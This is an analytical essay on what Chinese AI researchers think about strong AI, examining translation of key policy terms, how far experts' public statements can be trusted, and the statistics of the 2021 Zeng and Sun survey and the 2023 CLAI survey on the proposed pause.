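# What Chinese AI Researchers Think About Governing and Developing Strong AI

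## Terms, people and kinds of evidence

Chinese AI researchers disagree about whether people can or should build machines as capable as humans, and about what rules should govern the attempt. An early record of their opinions is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a survey of 1,032 people in China that the Beijing researchers Zeng Yi and Sun Kang ran between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most respondents thought strong AI was achievable, wanted it developed, and also expected it to put human existence at risk.

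Zeng's organisation, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), ran the survey with an ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed nonprofit research institute founded in 2018, helped to recruit experts, as did three national learned societies, the Chinese Association of Automation (CAA), the China Computer Federation (CCF) and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI). The evidence since 2021 also includes speeches, technical papers and signed pledges from researchers, and standards and policy documents from the state. The meaning of much of this material depends on a few Chinese terms with no exact English equivalent.

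### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

In their survey, Zeng and Sun define narrow AI as AI that completes specific tasks and cannot extend itself to others. Autonomous AI can adapt to challenges from its surroundings, and it may match a particular animal or resemble none. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is autonomous AI that has reached human level in every respect and can complete every task that humans can. Superintelligence is AGI that has surpassed humans in all aspects of human intelligence. They use "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence.

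Under this definition, a system that beat most professionals at desk work but failed at some ordinary human task would not count as strong AI. The definition also covers both machines equal to people and machines far beyond them, so a respondent who would welcome the first but forbid the second could not express that by answering yes or no to "should strong AI be developed?".

Philosophers have also used "strong AI", in a sense associated with John Searle, for the thesis that a suitably programmed machine would have a real mind and not merely act as if it had one. Under Zeng and Sun's definitions, a machine with no inner life would qualify as strong AI if it could do everything people do. Some of their respondents seem to have mixed the two senses. One reason they gave for thinking strong AI impossible was that machines cannot produce consciousness or emotions. This counts against strong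 AI in Zeng and Sun's sense only if doing everything people do requires a mind.

"Consciousness" is an ambiguous word in Chinese safety writing too. Karson Elmgren's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI by Huang Tiejun (now BAAI's chairman), the computer scientist Gao Wen and five colleagues. In one place the word appears to mean the human ability to learn from few examples, and in another the quality that would let a machine evade human control. A Chinese scientist who warns of "conscious" AI may well mean a system that plans and pursues goals of its own.

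An existential risk is a risk that humanity perishes or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making a system pursue what people intend, and frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Gao and Huang's paper describes it as a route to machines far beyond human ability, with a catastrophic outcome unless people prepare countermeasures.

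The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AI that matches people at everything or simply AI with many uses. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rendered it as "general purpose" in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview with the Peking University researcher Zhu Songchun. They wrote in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, and seldom one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who also work at CSET, disagree. They told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. The term's origin supports their view, since the researcher Pei Wang proposed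 the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

The choice between "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" as a translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* affects how people interpret Chinese policy. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing risks. The five-year plan published in March 2026 includes a clause about exploring paths toward it. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant took the clause as a commitment to AGI, and another replied that "general-purpose" was the better translation. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, read the term as AGI in local programmes going back to 2020. Jamestown's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s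 AI Strategy* relies on that reading for the much broader claim in its title.

When a term is ambiguous, an accompanying definition sometimes makes its meaning clear. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that the state-run Economic Daily explained the Politburo's term as AI with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. That description does not measure AI against human ability. Zhu Songchun's definition is much more demanding. It requires AI to handle unlimited tasks, notice unprompted what needs doing, and make decisions based on its own values, which is close to the 2021 survey's definition of AGI.

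### Anquan and "healthy and orderly development"

*Anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers and political threats. Translators have rendered it differently in the same phrase. Stanford's DigiChina project translated a Party formula for AI as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, while CSET used "safety" for the same word in 2025. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

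The political meaning of *anquan* is broad. Hellström's *Security*, a dictionary entry on Party vocabulary, explains that state security (*guojia anquan*) means consolidating the Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad, and that it includes economic and cultural security and social stability. Xi Jinping used *anquan* in more than one sense in one passage of his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026. In the Chinese wording reported by the Hong Kong newspaper am730 in *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」*, he asked for AI that is *anquan* and always under human control, then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national *anquan* in AI. Xinhua's English report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), uses "secure" for the first and "security" for the second, so an English reader could easily take the whole passage to be about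 geopolitics.

Context often narrows the meaning of *anquan*. When Party leaders called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, they listed it with food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. Sheehan inferred that they meant large-scale threats to the public, since they dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

The standard official phrase for the pace of AI is "healthy and orderly development" (健康有序发展). Xi used it at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, calling for such development in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At the only earlier Politburo session on AI, in 2018, he called for "healthy development", the phrase in the headline of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

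Judging by the rest of the 2025 speech, orderly development means that AI advances under state guidance while the authorities manage the risks. Xi wanted China to win superiority in AI, master advanced chips and basic software, and use AI to speed up every branch of science. He also wanted faster work on laws and ethical rules, and systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua's account mentions no ceiling on capability and no pause. A People's Daily article of August 2026, *向上向善 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (roughly, "For good: promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI"), likens AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Chinese policy advisers often cite an older Party saying that failure to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*, which implies that delay is dangerous.

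"Orderly" also has an economic meaning. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on high-technology industry in October 2026. They applied "healthy and orderly" to drones and air taxis, and warned officials against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors. A researcher who endorses orderly development may therefore be worried about extinction or wasted subsidies, or may only be using the expected phrase. Zeng and Sun gave the orderly development of AI as one purpose of their survey.

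### Who the researchers are

Four groups supply most of the opinions on record.

Senior academicians are members of the national academies who have had long careers and often sit on advisory bodies. One is Zhang Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helped to set up AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978. Heads of state-backed laboratories, such as Zhou Bowen at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, decide what their institutes work on. Company researchers build the commercial models, but executives often speak for them in public. For example, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in March 2024 on lines that AI development should not cross. Governance scholars work in law and public policy. Xue Lan, a specialist in technology policy, chaired the expert committee that wrote ethical norms for AI for the Ministry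 of Science and Technology in 2021.

The groups overlap. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, and Huang Tiejun holds both a post at BAAI and a chair at Peking University. Sheehan observes that, compared with their American peers, Chinese academics carry more weight in policy debates, while Chinese business leaders have less desire and less room to argue in public. He also found that, up to 2024, China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research. We can therefore learn more from public statements about professors than about the engineers who train the largest models.

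### Three kinds of evidence and what distorts them

Anonymous surveys remove most of the reason to please a superior or a foreign colleague, but they don't prevent bias from who chooses to answer. Zeng and Sun released their questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging app WeChat, through friend groups and personal feeds, so the sample leans towards people within reach of the team's network. AI scholars and AI developers together made up about 29% of respondents, and 38% came from professions outside research. People could also skip questions, and 23% gave no answer when asked about the benefits of strong AI. Such a sample can show that a view is common among the people it reached, but its percentages are not estimates for Chinese AI researchers as a whole.

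Public speeches and papers are attributed to named people, and they give reasons, which survey answers mostly lack. But a speaker in China has to stay within what the Party permits, and may also want prestige or customers. Translation also distorts the picture, because readers abroad mostly see statements that somebody thought worth translating into English.

Actions such as signatures and spending can be hard to interpret, even though they look more solid. An actor can sign for many reasons. China joined the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at the British safety summit in November 2023. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had worried openly about being excluded from international rule-making, so Sheehan did not count the signature as proof that the leadership shared the fears in the text. Spending is harder to fake but also harder to observe from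 outside. Even a visible budget for *anquan* might pay for either research on loss of control or filtering political content.

### The dispute over public statements

Some observers give almost no weight to public warnings from Chinese experts, because they suspect the experts are speaking to a foreign audience or repeating what the leadership wants said. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, went further, telling a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel to the American conversation about the risks. He worried that the United States would hamper itself and move too slowly.

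The point about foreign audiences has some merit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to an internationally connected group of policy advocates. They wanted a body that could join global discussions of frontier risks and still fit China's domestic politics, so they had to address foreign and domestic audiences at once.

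Elmgren replies that most of the statements he collected, from Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches given in person to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. If they were meant to mislead foreigners, the operation would be remarkably incompetent and would mainly affect Chinese public opinion. He answers the charge of repetition by arguing that intellectuals have considerable room to speak their minds where the top leadership has not yet settled its view. He concedes that prominent people sometimes act as mouthpieces, and that some experts may take up AI safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted scientists. He thinks this is more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is.

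Elmgren picked three scientists who are unusually vocal about safety, so his examples are good evidence against Mahnken's suspicion but little evidence of how common such views are. His other premise, that the leadership has left questions open, has independent support. In *Forum*, Webster and Loke's collection of specialist comments on the April 2025 Politburo session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI point out that Xi called the risks "unprecedented" but named no technology or scenario. Helen Toner of CSET notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the official account.

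We learn less from an expert's statement when the leadership has already settled the matter. An expert who says in 2026 that AI must always remain under human control is repeating Xi. But Xue Lan's committee used that wording in September 2021, two years before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative took up nearly the same words. This does not prove that the committee persuaded anyone, but it does show that an expert can take a position before it becomes the official line. Statements are more informative on matters the official line doesn't address, such as how much money should go to safety research or whether developers should ever stop.

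Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, raises a different objection. He questions what Chinese speakers mean by "AI safety" more than whether they are sincere about it. His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI that the internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must test their models against at least 2,000 questions, refreshed at least monthly, across 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety pledge three months earlier contributed to the standard. Colville concludes that their pledge probably meant *anquan* in the regulator's sense, with political security first. He also asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes for Uyghur cultural preservation. Two gave reassurances about government policy without naming any programmes,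 and the third listed some but steered towards government-sponsored ones.

Colville's reading is persuasive for companies, since no model can launch legally in China without passing the regulator's tests. But official safety work is not necessarily just censorship. CSET translated an earlier standard of the same kind and found that it covered widely recognised concerns, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, as well as political ones. Colville's reading also hardly applies to scientists who describe a specific danger. Gao and Huang, for example, wrote about machines that improve themselves beyond human control, which is clearly not a worry about forbidden topics. When a speaker says only *anquan*, Colville's reading is still a sensible default.

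Three tests help with any particular statement.

The first is the intended audience. In 2015 Huang published an article in China on a machine "superbrain" and ended it with a line from Alan Turing translated into classical Chinese, which was very unlikely to be meant for foreign readers. But writing for a domestic audience does not guarantee candour, because that audience may include the officials who approve budgets.

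The second is consistency over time. Zhang Bo was warning about uncontrollable AI before ChatGPT made the subject popular, and Huang's forecast for AGI has stayed near 2045 for about a decade. Huang has been less consistent about remedies. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, and later said the right response was to build stronger defences, though he did not disown the letter.

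The last test is what a speaker spends or risks to back his words, which helps separate people who sound alike. Zhou says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory funds one of China's largest bodies of safety research. Huang has called for investing as much in managing risks as in development, but according to Elmgren, BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research under him. Zhang Bo may benefit from his warnings, given what RealAI sells, although his long record counts in his favour. Calling for "healthy" AI carries no risk, but calling for a halt runs against the Party's view of development, so it deserves more weight when someone does it in Chinese and under his own name.

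None of the three tests works on an anonymous survey answer. The respondent has no audience to please and loses nothing by answering, and nobody can compare the answer with what the same person said before. That makes the 2021 answers a useful check on the speeches, though only for the kinds of people who chose to respond.

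## What the 2021 survey on strong AI found

Zeng and Sun ran their survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021. It had 13 questions, which people could answer on a phone or a computer. Zeng and Sun received 1,049 responses, discarded 17 as invalid, and published their analysis of the remaining 1,032 in March 2023.

The 63 experts who joined the survey through BAAI and the three learned societies held honours such as society fellowships. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean at the time, took part in the first discussions of the survey and helped reach the other organisations.

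AI scholars made up 14.15% of the sample (146 people) and AI developers 14.73% (152). Another 27.33% (282) worked in other natural sciences, 5.33% (55) in the humanities and social sciences, and 38.47% (397) in other professions. Zeng and Sun write that they mainly surveyed young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, but about seven in ten respondents came from outside AI. They give most results only as percentages, so the head counts here and below are calculated from the percentages.

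### The main results

More than 76% of the people working in AI thought strong AI was achievable, and Zeng and Sun found no significant difference between them and respondents in other professions. Of all respondents, 77.13% (796 people) said strong AI should be developed, and 68.41% (706) said it posed an existential risk to humans.

The survey also had two questions about coexistence, one on people's willingness to live peacefully alongside strong AI and the other on its ability to do the same with them. About 69% said yes to each question. The exact figures are 68.51% and 68.99%, a difference of five people, but Zeng and Sun are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which question. Some respondents added that harmony would depend mainly on humans.

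Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64% (35 of 55). Zeng and Sun infer that these scholars worry more about ethics and safety. If the group had answered like everyone else, about 43 would have said yes, so the finding depends on eight people. The gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, which would be modest evidence of a real difference if the sample had been random and this had been the only comparison. But Zeng and Sun picked out the lowest of five groups, and a gap this size can easily occur by chance when there are several groups and several questions.

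People working in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk, and Zeng and Sun describe them as more optimistic about strong AI. But people in AI and the other natural sciences were also more likely than humanities scholars and people in other professions to say that strong AI would never arrive. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore come from people who see no risk because they don't expect strong AI to exist. Testing this would require each person's full set of answers, and the published analysis gives only totals.

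### The honoured respondents

Zeng and Sun analysed the fellows and distinguished scholars separately. They count 63 of them, but the percentages match a total of 62, or 61 on one question.

| Respondent's view | All respondents | Honoured respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is achievable | over 76% (people in AI only) | 80.65% (50 of 62) |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% (796 of 1,032) | 79.03% (49 of 62) |
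| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% (706 of 1,032) | 72.13% (44 of 61) |
| Humans are willing to coexist with it | about 69% | 75.81% (47 of 62) |
| It can coexist with humans | about 69% | 69.35% (43 of 62) |

The sample in the third row is too small to show that China's most distinguished AI scholars worry more than other people. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.7213 and *n* = 61, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the plausible range is 61% to 83%. The figure for all respondents, 68.41%, is well inside that range. If two of the 61 had changed their answers, the gap would have practically disappeared.

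The same goes for the one difference that Zeng and Sun call clear, on whether humans are willing to coexist with strong AI. The count among honoured respondents was about four people higher than the overall rate would predict, and the margin of error is again about 11 points. The formula also assumes random sampling, but the societies and BAAI chose whom to invite, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

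A majority of these senior people still saw an existential risk, even at the bottom of the range. In mid-2021, 44 fellows and distinguished scholars gave that answer anonymously. Zeng and Sun's description of the group as "more optimistic and positive" fits its answers on development and coexistence, but not its answer on existential risk.

The honoured respondents also forecast the highest animal level that autonomous AI would reach by 2030. Their answers were:

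- none by that date: 27.42% (17 people)
- impossible to achieve: 6.45% (4)
- the roundworm *C. elegans*: 8.06% (5)
- fruit fly: 20.97% (13)
- zebrafish: 8.06% (5)
- rat: 16.13% (10)
- marmoset, a small monkey: 8.06% (5)
- human: 4.84% (3)

Of the 62 people who answered, about two-thirds expected AI to reach at least worm-level autonomy within nine years, and the median answer was the fruit fly. Four out of five people in the group thought strong AI was achievable, but most expected no more than insect-level autonomy in that time.

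This forecast will be hard to score in 2030. Zeng and Sun's definitions allow for autonomous AI that resembles no animal, but the answers they report all place AI on a scale of animals. A system that could write good essays but not find its way around a maze would have no obvious place on that scale.

### The reasons people gave

Respondents who doubted that strong AI was achievable gave two kinds of reason. Some gave technical reasons, saying that present technology is inadequate, that machines cannot produce consciousness or emotions, or that the human brain is too complex to imitate. Others cited risk, ethics and public opinion, which are reasons not to build strong AI but have little bearing on whether it can be built. Some of the people who answered that strong AI was not achievable may have meant that it should not be built, in which case the share who thought it technically possible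 was somewhat higher than the published figure.

The doubters among the honoured respondents were more specific. One view was that humans know very little about the nature of their own intelligence and that current scientific methods cannot uncover how it forms. Another was that computing still rests on mathematical logic and so cannot reflect the probabilistic character of human society. The same respondent added that people keep progressing through contact with their natural environment, which strong AI could not reproduce. The argument about logic was weak even in 2021, because machine-learning systems running on logical hardware already learned statistical patterns from data. The argument about human intelligence is better, but it rules out strong AI only if engineers must understand the human mind before they can match it.

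When Zeng and Sun asked what risks strong AI posed, respondents most often worried that it would be uncontrollable and might therefore challenge or even destroy humanity. They also wrote about unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, unfairness, and machines that enslave or rule people. The honoured respondents listed self-awareness, competition for resources, unlimited lifespan, attacks on humans who do not share the machine's ideology, and the lack of trustworthy guarantees.

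Zeng and Sun group all of this under "ethical issues", and they name concern about these issues as the main influence on whether people thought strong AI should be developed. They give no counts for the written answers on risk and do not explain how they sorted them, so we can't tell how much of the concern was about losing control and how much was about losing jobs. Those two concerns would call for very different policies.

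Of all respondents, 73.06% (754 people) described some benefit of strong AI, and 3.97% (41) saw none, were unsure, or thought the harms were greater. The remaining 237 left the question blank. Respondents most often mentioned higher productivity, with machines replacing or strengthening human mental labour, repetitive work and coordination. They also mentioned convenience, having machines do dangerous jobs, and exploring unknown fields. Honoured respondents who favoured development hoped strong AI would help prevent natural disasters and explore the universe. A few people feared it would make humans lazier, or thought its benefits could be achieved by other means.

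About 95% of those who answered saw a benefit. But the question, "What are the benefits of Strong AI?", implies that there are some, so sceptics may well have skipped it.

### The comparison with foreign forecasts

Zeng and Sun's data do not support their conclusion that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad, and they based that conclusion on an invalid comparison.

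Zeng and Sun asked respondents when they expected strong AI. The most popular answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". In total, 89.08% of all respondents and 87.88% of those in AI chose a date, counting "after 2120" as one. Zeng and Sun compared these figures with a survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). They reported that 90% of the AI scholars in that survey expected strong AI by around 2109, and 90% of the robotics scholars by around 2118. The Chinese forecasts looked later because the total reached about 90% only when "after 2120" was included.

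Walsh found something different. In early 2017, he asked 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2035, 2061 and 2109 for the AI experts, and 2033, 2065 and 2118 for the robotics experts. So 2109 is the year by which a typical AI expert felt 90% sure computers could do this, not the year by which 90% of experts expected it.

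The Chinese figure of 89.08% is the share of respondents who named a date for strong AI and so did not reject it altogether. It contains no information about when they expected strong AI, because it would have been 100% whether every respondent had chosen 2030 or "after 2120".

A better comparison would use Walsh's 50% dates, because someone asked for a single year will probably choose one that seems about as likely to be too early as too late. The most popular Chinese answer, 2050, is eleven years earlier than the 2061 given by Walsh's AI experts. I would not conclude much from this gap, because so many people chose "after 2120" that the median Chinese answer could be well past 2050. The definitions also differ, since strong AI has to match people at everything, while Walsh asked only about most professions.

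Other evidence points against Zeng and Sun's conclusion. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years from 2016 among researchers who took their first degree in China, and 76 years among those who took it in the United States. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for Asia as a whole in 2022 and 2023, with researchers educated there expecting such machines sooner than those educated in North America. Many of these people now work outside Asia, and all of them publish at international venues, so they may differ from researchers in Beijing or Shenzhen. Still, these results would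 be surprising if Chinese researchers expected strong AI unusually late.

Zeng and Sun also compare their results with a 2016 survey by the American AI researcher Oren Etzioni. They report that 75% of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought superintelligence was achievable, which is close to their own 76%. But as Walsh describes it, Etzioni asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve superintelligence, not whether it was achievable, and offered four answers. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never, so the 75% is everyone who chose an answer other than never.

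The comparable Chinese figure is therefore the 87.88% of people in AI who named a date. By this measure, the Chinese respondents were less sceptical than the American association's fellows: at most about 12% of the Chinese group ruled out strong AI, compared with 25% of the fellows. Some of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. Etzioni asked only about superintelligence, whereas Chinese respondents could name the year when machines would merely equal people.

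Etzioni's survey doesn't help in judging the Chinese answers on existential risk, because Etzioni asked no questions about threats. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed this out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and noted that he had still presented his results as evidence that few experts see AI as a threat.

Among the Chinese respondents who work in AI, 76% said strong AI was achievable but 88% named a date for it, so roughly one in eight named a date for something they had not called achievable. Some may have used "after 2120" as a polite way of saying never. Others may have been unsure and named a year because they were asked when. Either way, the size of the majority who called strong AI achievable depends a good deal on how Zeng and Sun worded the question.

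### How much weight the percentages can bear

The survey's main weakness is self-selection, which a larger sample of the same kind would not fix. The sample of 1,032 people is large enough, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three points.

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 named researchers, and 21% replied. Their invitation did not mention the topic, so that people with strong views about AI would be no more likely than others to reply. They also compared respondents with a random sample of those who had not replied, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. Zeng and Sun could do none of this for the Chinese survey, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

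Self-selection may have a large effect on answers to questions like these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an AI risk event at Harvard. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. The paper gives several likely causes for the difference, including self-selection, a change of wording, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

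It is hard to guess which way the bias runs in the Chinese survey. People who answer 13 questions about strong AI probably find the idea more plausible than people who scroll past, so the share who called it achievable is likely too high. They may also be keener on it, more frightened by it, or both. My best guess is that most Chinese AI researchers in 2021 would have called strong AI achievable and worth developing, since figures in the high seventies would still leave a majority unless the bias were very large. I am less confident about the 68% on existential risk, particularly because people in AI were below the average on that question.

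Zeng and Sun see it as an advantage that they ran the survey before strong AI became a common topic, because the answers better reflect people's original thinking. They are partly right. The survey took place in mid-2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so neither could have influenced the answers. But many respondents were probably giving a first reaction to a remote idea, and such reactions change easily.

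Forecasts abroad have changed. Researchers in a 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061, and a 2022 survey put that date at 2060, according to Grace and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) also reported 2060, from a late-2019 survey with a slightly looser definition. The date moved to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The next round, in December 2024, put it at 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Between those last two rounds, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 5% to 10%. A forecast of 2050 was about ten years earlier than the typical one abroad in 2021, but would have been eight years later than it in late 2024. The Chinese answers date from 2021, so it would be a mistake to quote them as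 current.

### Why people who saw an existential risk still favoured development

Although the two main results may seem contradictory, at least 470 respondents both saw an existential risk and said that strong AI should be developed. They made up 45.5% of the whole sample and two-thirds of those who saw the risk. Overall, 68% of respondents (706 people) saw an existential risk and 77% wanted development. Only 236 did not say that strong AI should be developed, so even if all of them saw the risk, the other 470 who saw it must have supported development. The true overlap is probably larger. Among the honoured respondents, it was at least 31 out of 62.

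The wording of the question accounts for much of this. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI "poses existential risks", and both a person who thinks the chance is 1% and one who thinks it is 60% can honestly answer yes. Foreign researchers who had to give probabilities were also both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes from machines of this kind were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance. The share would presumably have been higher if the survey had counted any chance worth mentioning. So the Chinese figure of 68% doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese respondents were more worried than researchers elsewhere.

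Respondents may also have thought the risk was manageable. At least 37% said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can coexist harmoniously with humans. This makes sense if they believed the outcome depends on what people do beforehand, as some wrote.

Others may have favoured human-level machines while fearing superintelligence, since the term "strong AI" covers both. A person who expects strong AI in 2050 or after 2120 may also support research now because they assume there is plenty of time to make it safe.

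Some respondents may not have taken "existential risk" literally. Zeng and Sun's list of definitions for the survey covers six kinds of AI but not existential risk. A worker who feared for his livelihood might have answered yes. Such a reading is less likely among the honoured respondents, who gave reasons such as humans being unable to constrain the machine's behaviour.

I think the yes-or-no wording explains most of the apparent contradiction, and the belief that people can manage the risk explains much less. Someone who wants strong AI as soon as possible and someone who would wait fifty years for proof of safety would both answer yes to "Should strong AI be developed?" Asking for a probability would have helped to settle this, as would asking about conditions, such as whether development should go ahead before anyone knows how to control the result.

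### What Zeng and Sun recommend

Zeng and Sun argue that research on the dangers of strong AI should start well before strong AI exists. They accept the respondents' point that current technology cannot produce it, but reply that nobody can guarantee that solutions to the ethical problems will be ready when it arrives, so early work is "not groundless anxiety". This is a good argument, and because it depends on the stakes and on how long the solutions may take, it would be just as good if only 20% of the sample had seen an existential risk.

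They want the work to draw on many disciplines and involve the whole of society, because it concerns everyone's future. They say strong AI should be developed to be safe, controllable and trustworthy, and should serve harmonious coexistence and sustainable development. They also ask all countries not to use it for violence, such as in weapons, and say it should not become a tool for the strong to bully the weak.

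Zeng and Sun recommend principles but do not turn them into rules. They do not propose a regulator, a safety test that developers must pass, a budget for safety research, or a level of capability at which work should stop, so a government could endorse every recommendation without changing how its laboratories operate.

They write that trying to prevent strong AI would go against what most respondents thought. This fairly describes the 77.13% if preventing it means a permanent ban. The results do not show that the majority opposed a delay or strict conditions on development, because they include no question about either. Zeng's centre asked directly about a pause in a separate survey in 2023.

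## What other surveys found on pauses, mandatory rules and timelines

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 4 April, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence had surveyed 566 people in China about the proposal. Zeng, Sun and two colleagues published the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). About a third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, and nine in ten wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory.

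### The 2023 survey on the pause letter

CLAI collected the answers anonymously through an online questionnaire, from people in most of China's provinces. Of these people, 92% already knew about "giant AI models", and 85% had at least occasionally used products built on them. On the pause they answered as follows (the head counts in this section, too, come from the published percentages):

- pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months: 27.39% (155 people)
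- pause all large-model research for six months: 5.65% (32)
- do not pause: 30.57% (173)
- a pause would not be effective: 29.51% (167)

Another 39 people gave none of these four answers. Supporters of either pause outnumbered outright opponents by 187 to 173, but the gap is too small to mean much in a survey that anyone could choose to take.

Among people who work on large models, 45.71% opposed a pause, a higher share than among other respondents. Over 24% of them and of other AI and machine-learning researchers supported the pause on systems beyond GPT-4, and over 27% supported one pause or the other. CLAI judged this support not significantly lower than in other fields. Respondents in psychology, in health and biology, and in the humanities and social sciences were more favourable to a pause than those in AI and computer science.

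CLAI describes the 45.71% figure both as the share of pause opponents who work on large models and as the share of large-model workers who oppose a pause. Only the second is possible, because no whole number of people is 45.71% of the 173 opponents. The smallest group that fits this percentage and the others CLAI gives for large-model workers is 70 people, of whom 32 opposed a pause. If the group was that size, 141 of the other 496 respondents, or 28%, opposed it. The 17-point gap is probably more than chance, and it is unsurprising because a pause would interrupt large-model workers' own work.

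Supporters of a pause wrote that large models are opaque, that people might misuse or lose control of them, and that the models could take jobs or threaten human existence. Some said development was moving too fast for regulators, who had no effective method yet. CLAI also reports that 0.15% of its 566 participants considered large models dangerous as a tool of competition between nations. That figure must be a mistake, since it amounts to less than one person.

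People who opposed a pause or thought it futile had different reasons. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks. Others wanted development and governance to proceed together. Some thought that nobody would really stop, so calling for a pause was "just a show". Others thought large models were overrated, and some of them didn't want the state to shift its investment towards these models. Someone who expected GPT-4's successors to disappoint had no reason to stop them, so opposing the pause didn't necessarily mean wanting powerful AI quickly.

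### Why mandatory rules were more popular than a pause

CLAI asked respondents whether they supported "the ethics, safety, and governance framework being mandatory" for every large model used in social services. Of the respondents, 514 (90.81%) said yes, so at least 327, or 58% of the sample, supported mandatory rules without supporting a pause. Of the 173 who opposed a pause, 143 supported the framework. CLAI concludes that these people see the framework as the key to solving the problem.

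This is surely right for some of them, because they wrote that China should respond to the challenges of large models without halting development. But much of the difference comes from what people had to accept to agree with each proposal. The pause had a threshold, a minimum length and an obvious downside. CLAI's question about the framework did not specify who would write the rules, what they would forbid or what would happen to a developer who broke them. Someone imagining an annual ethics course and someone imagining a licence for every new model could both say yes.

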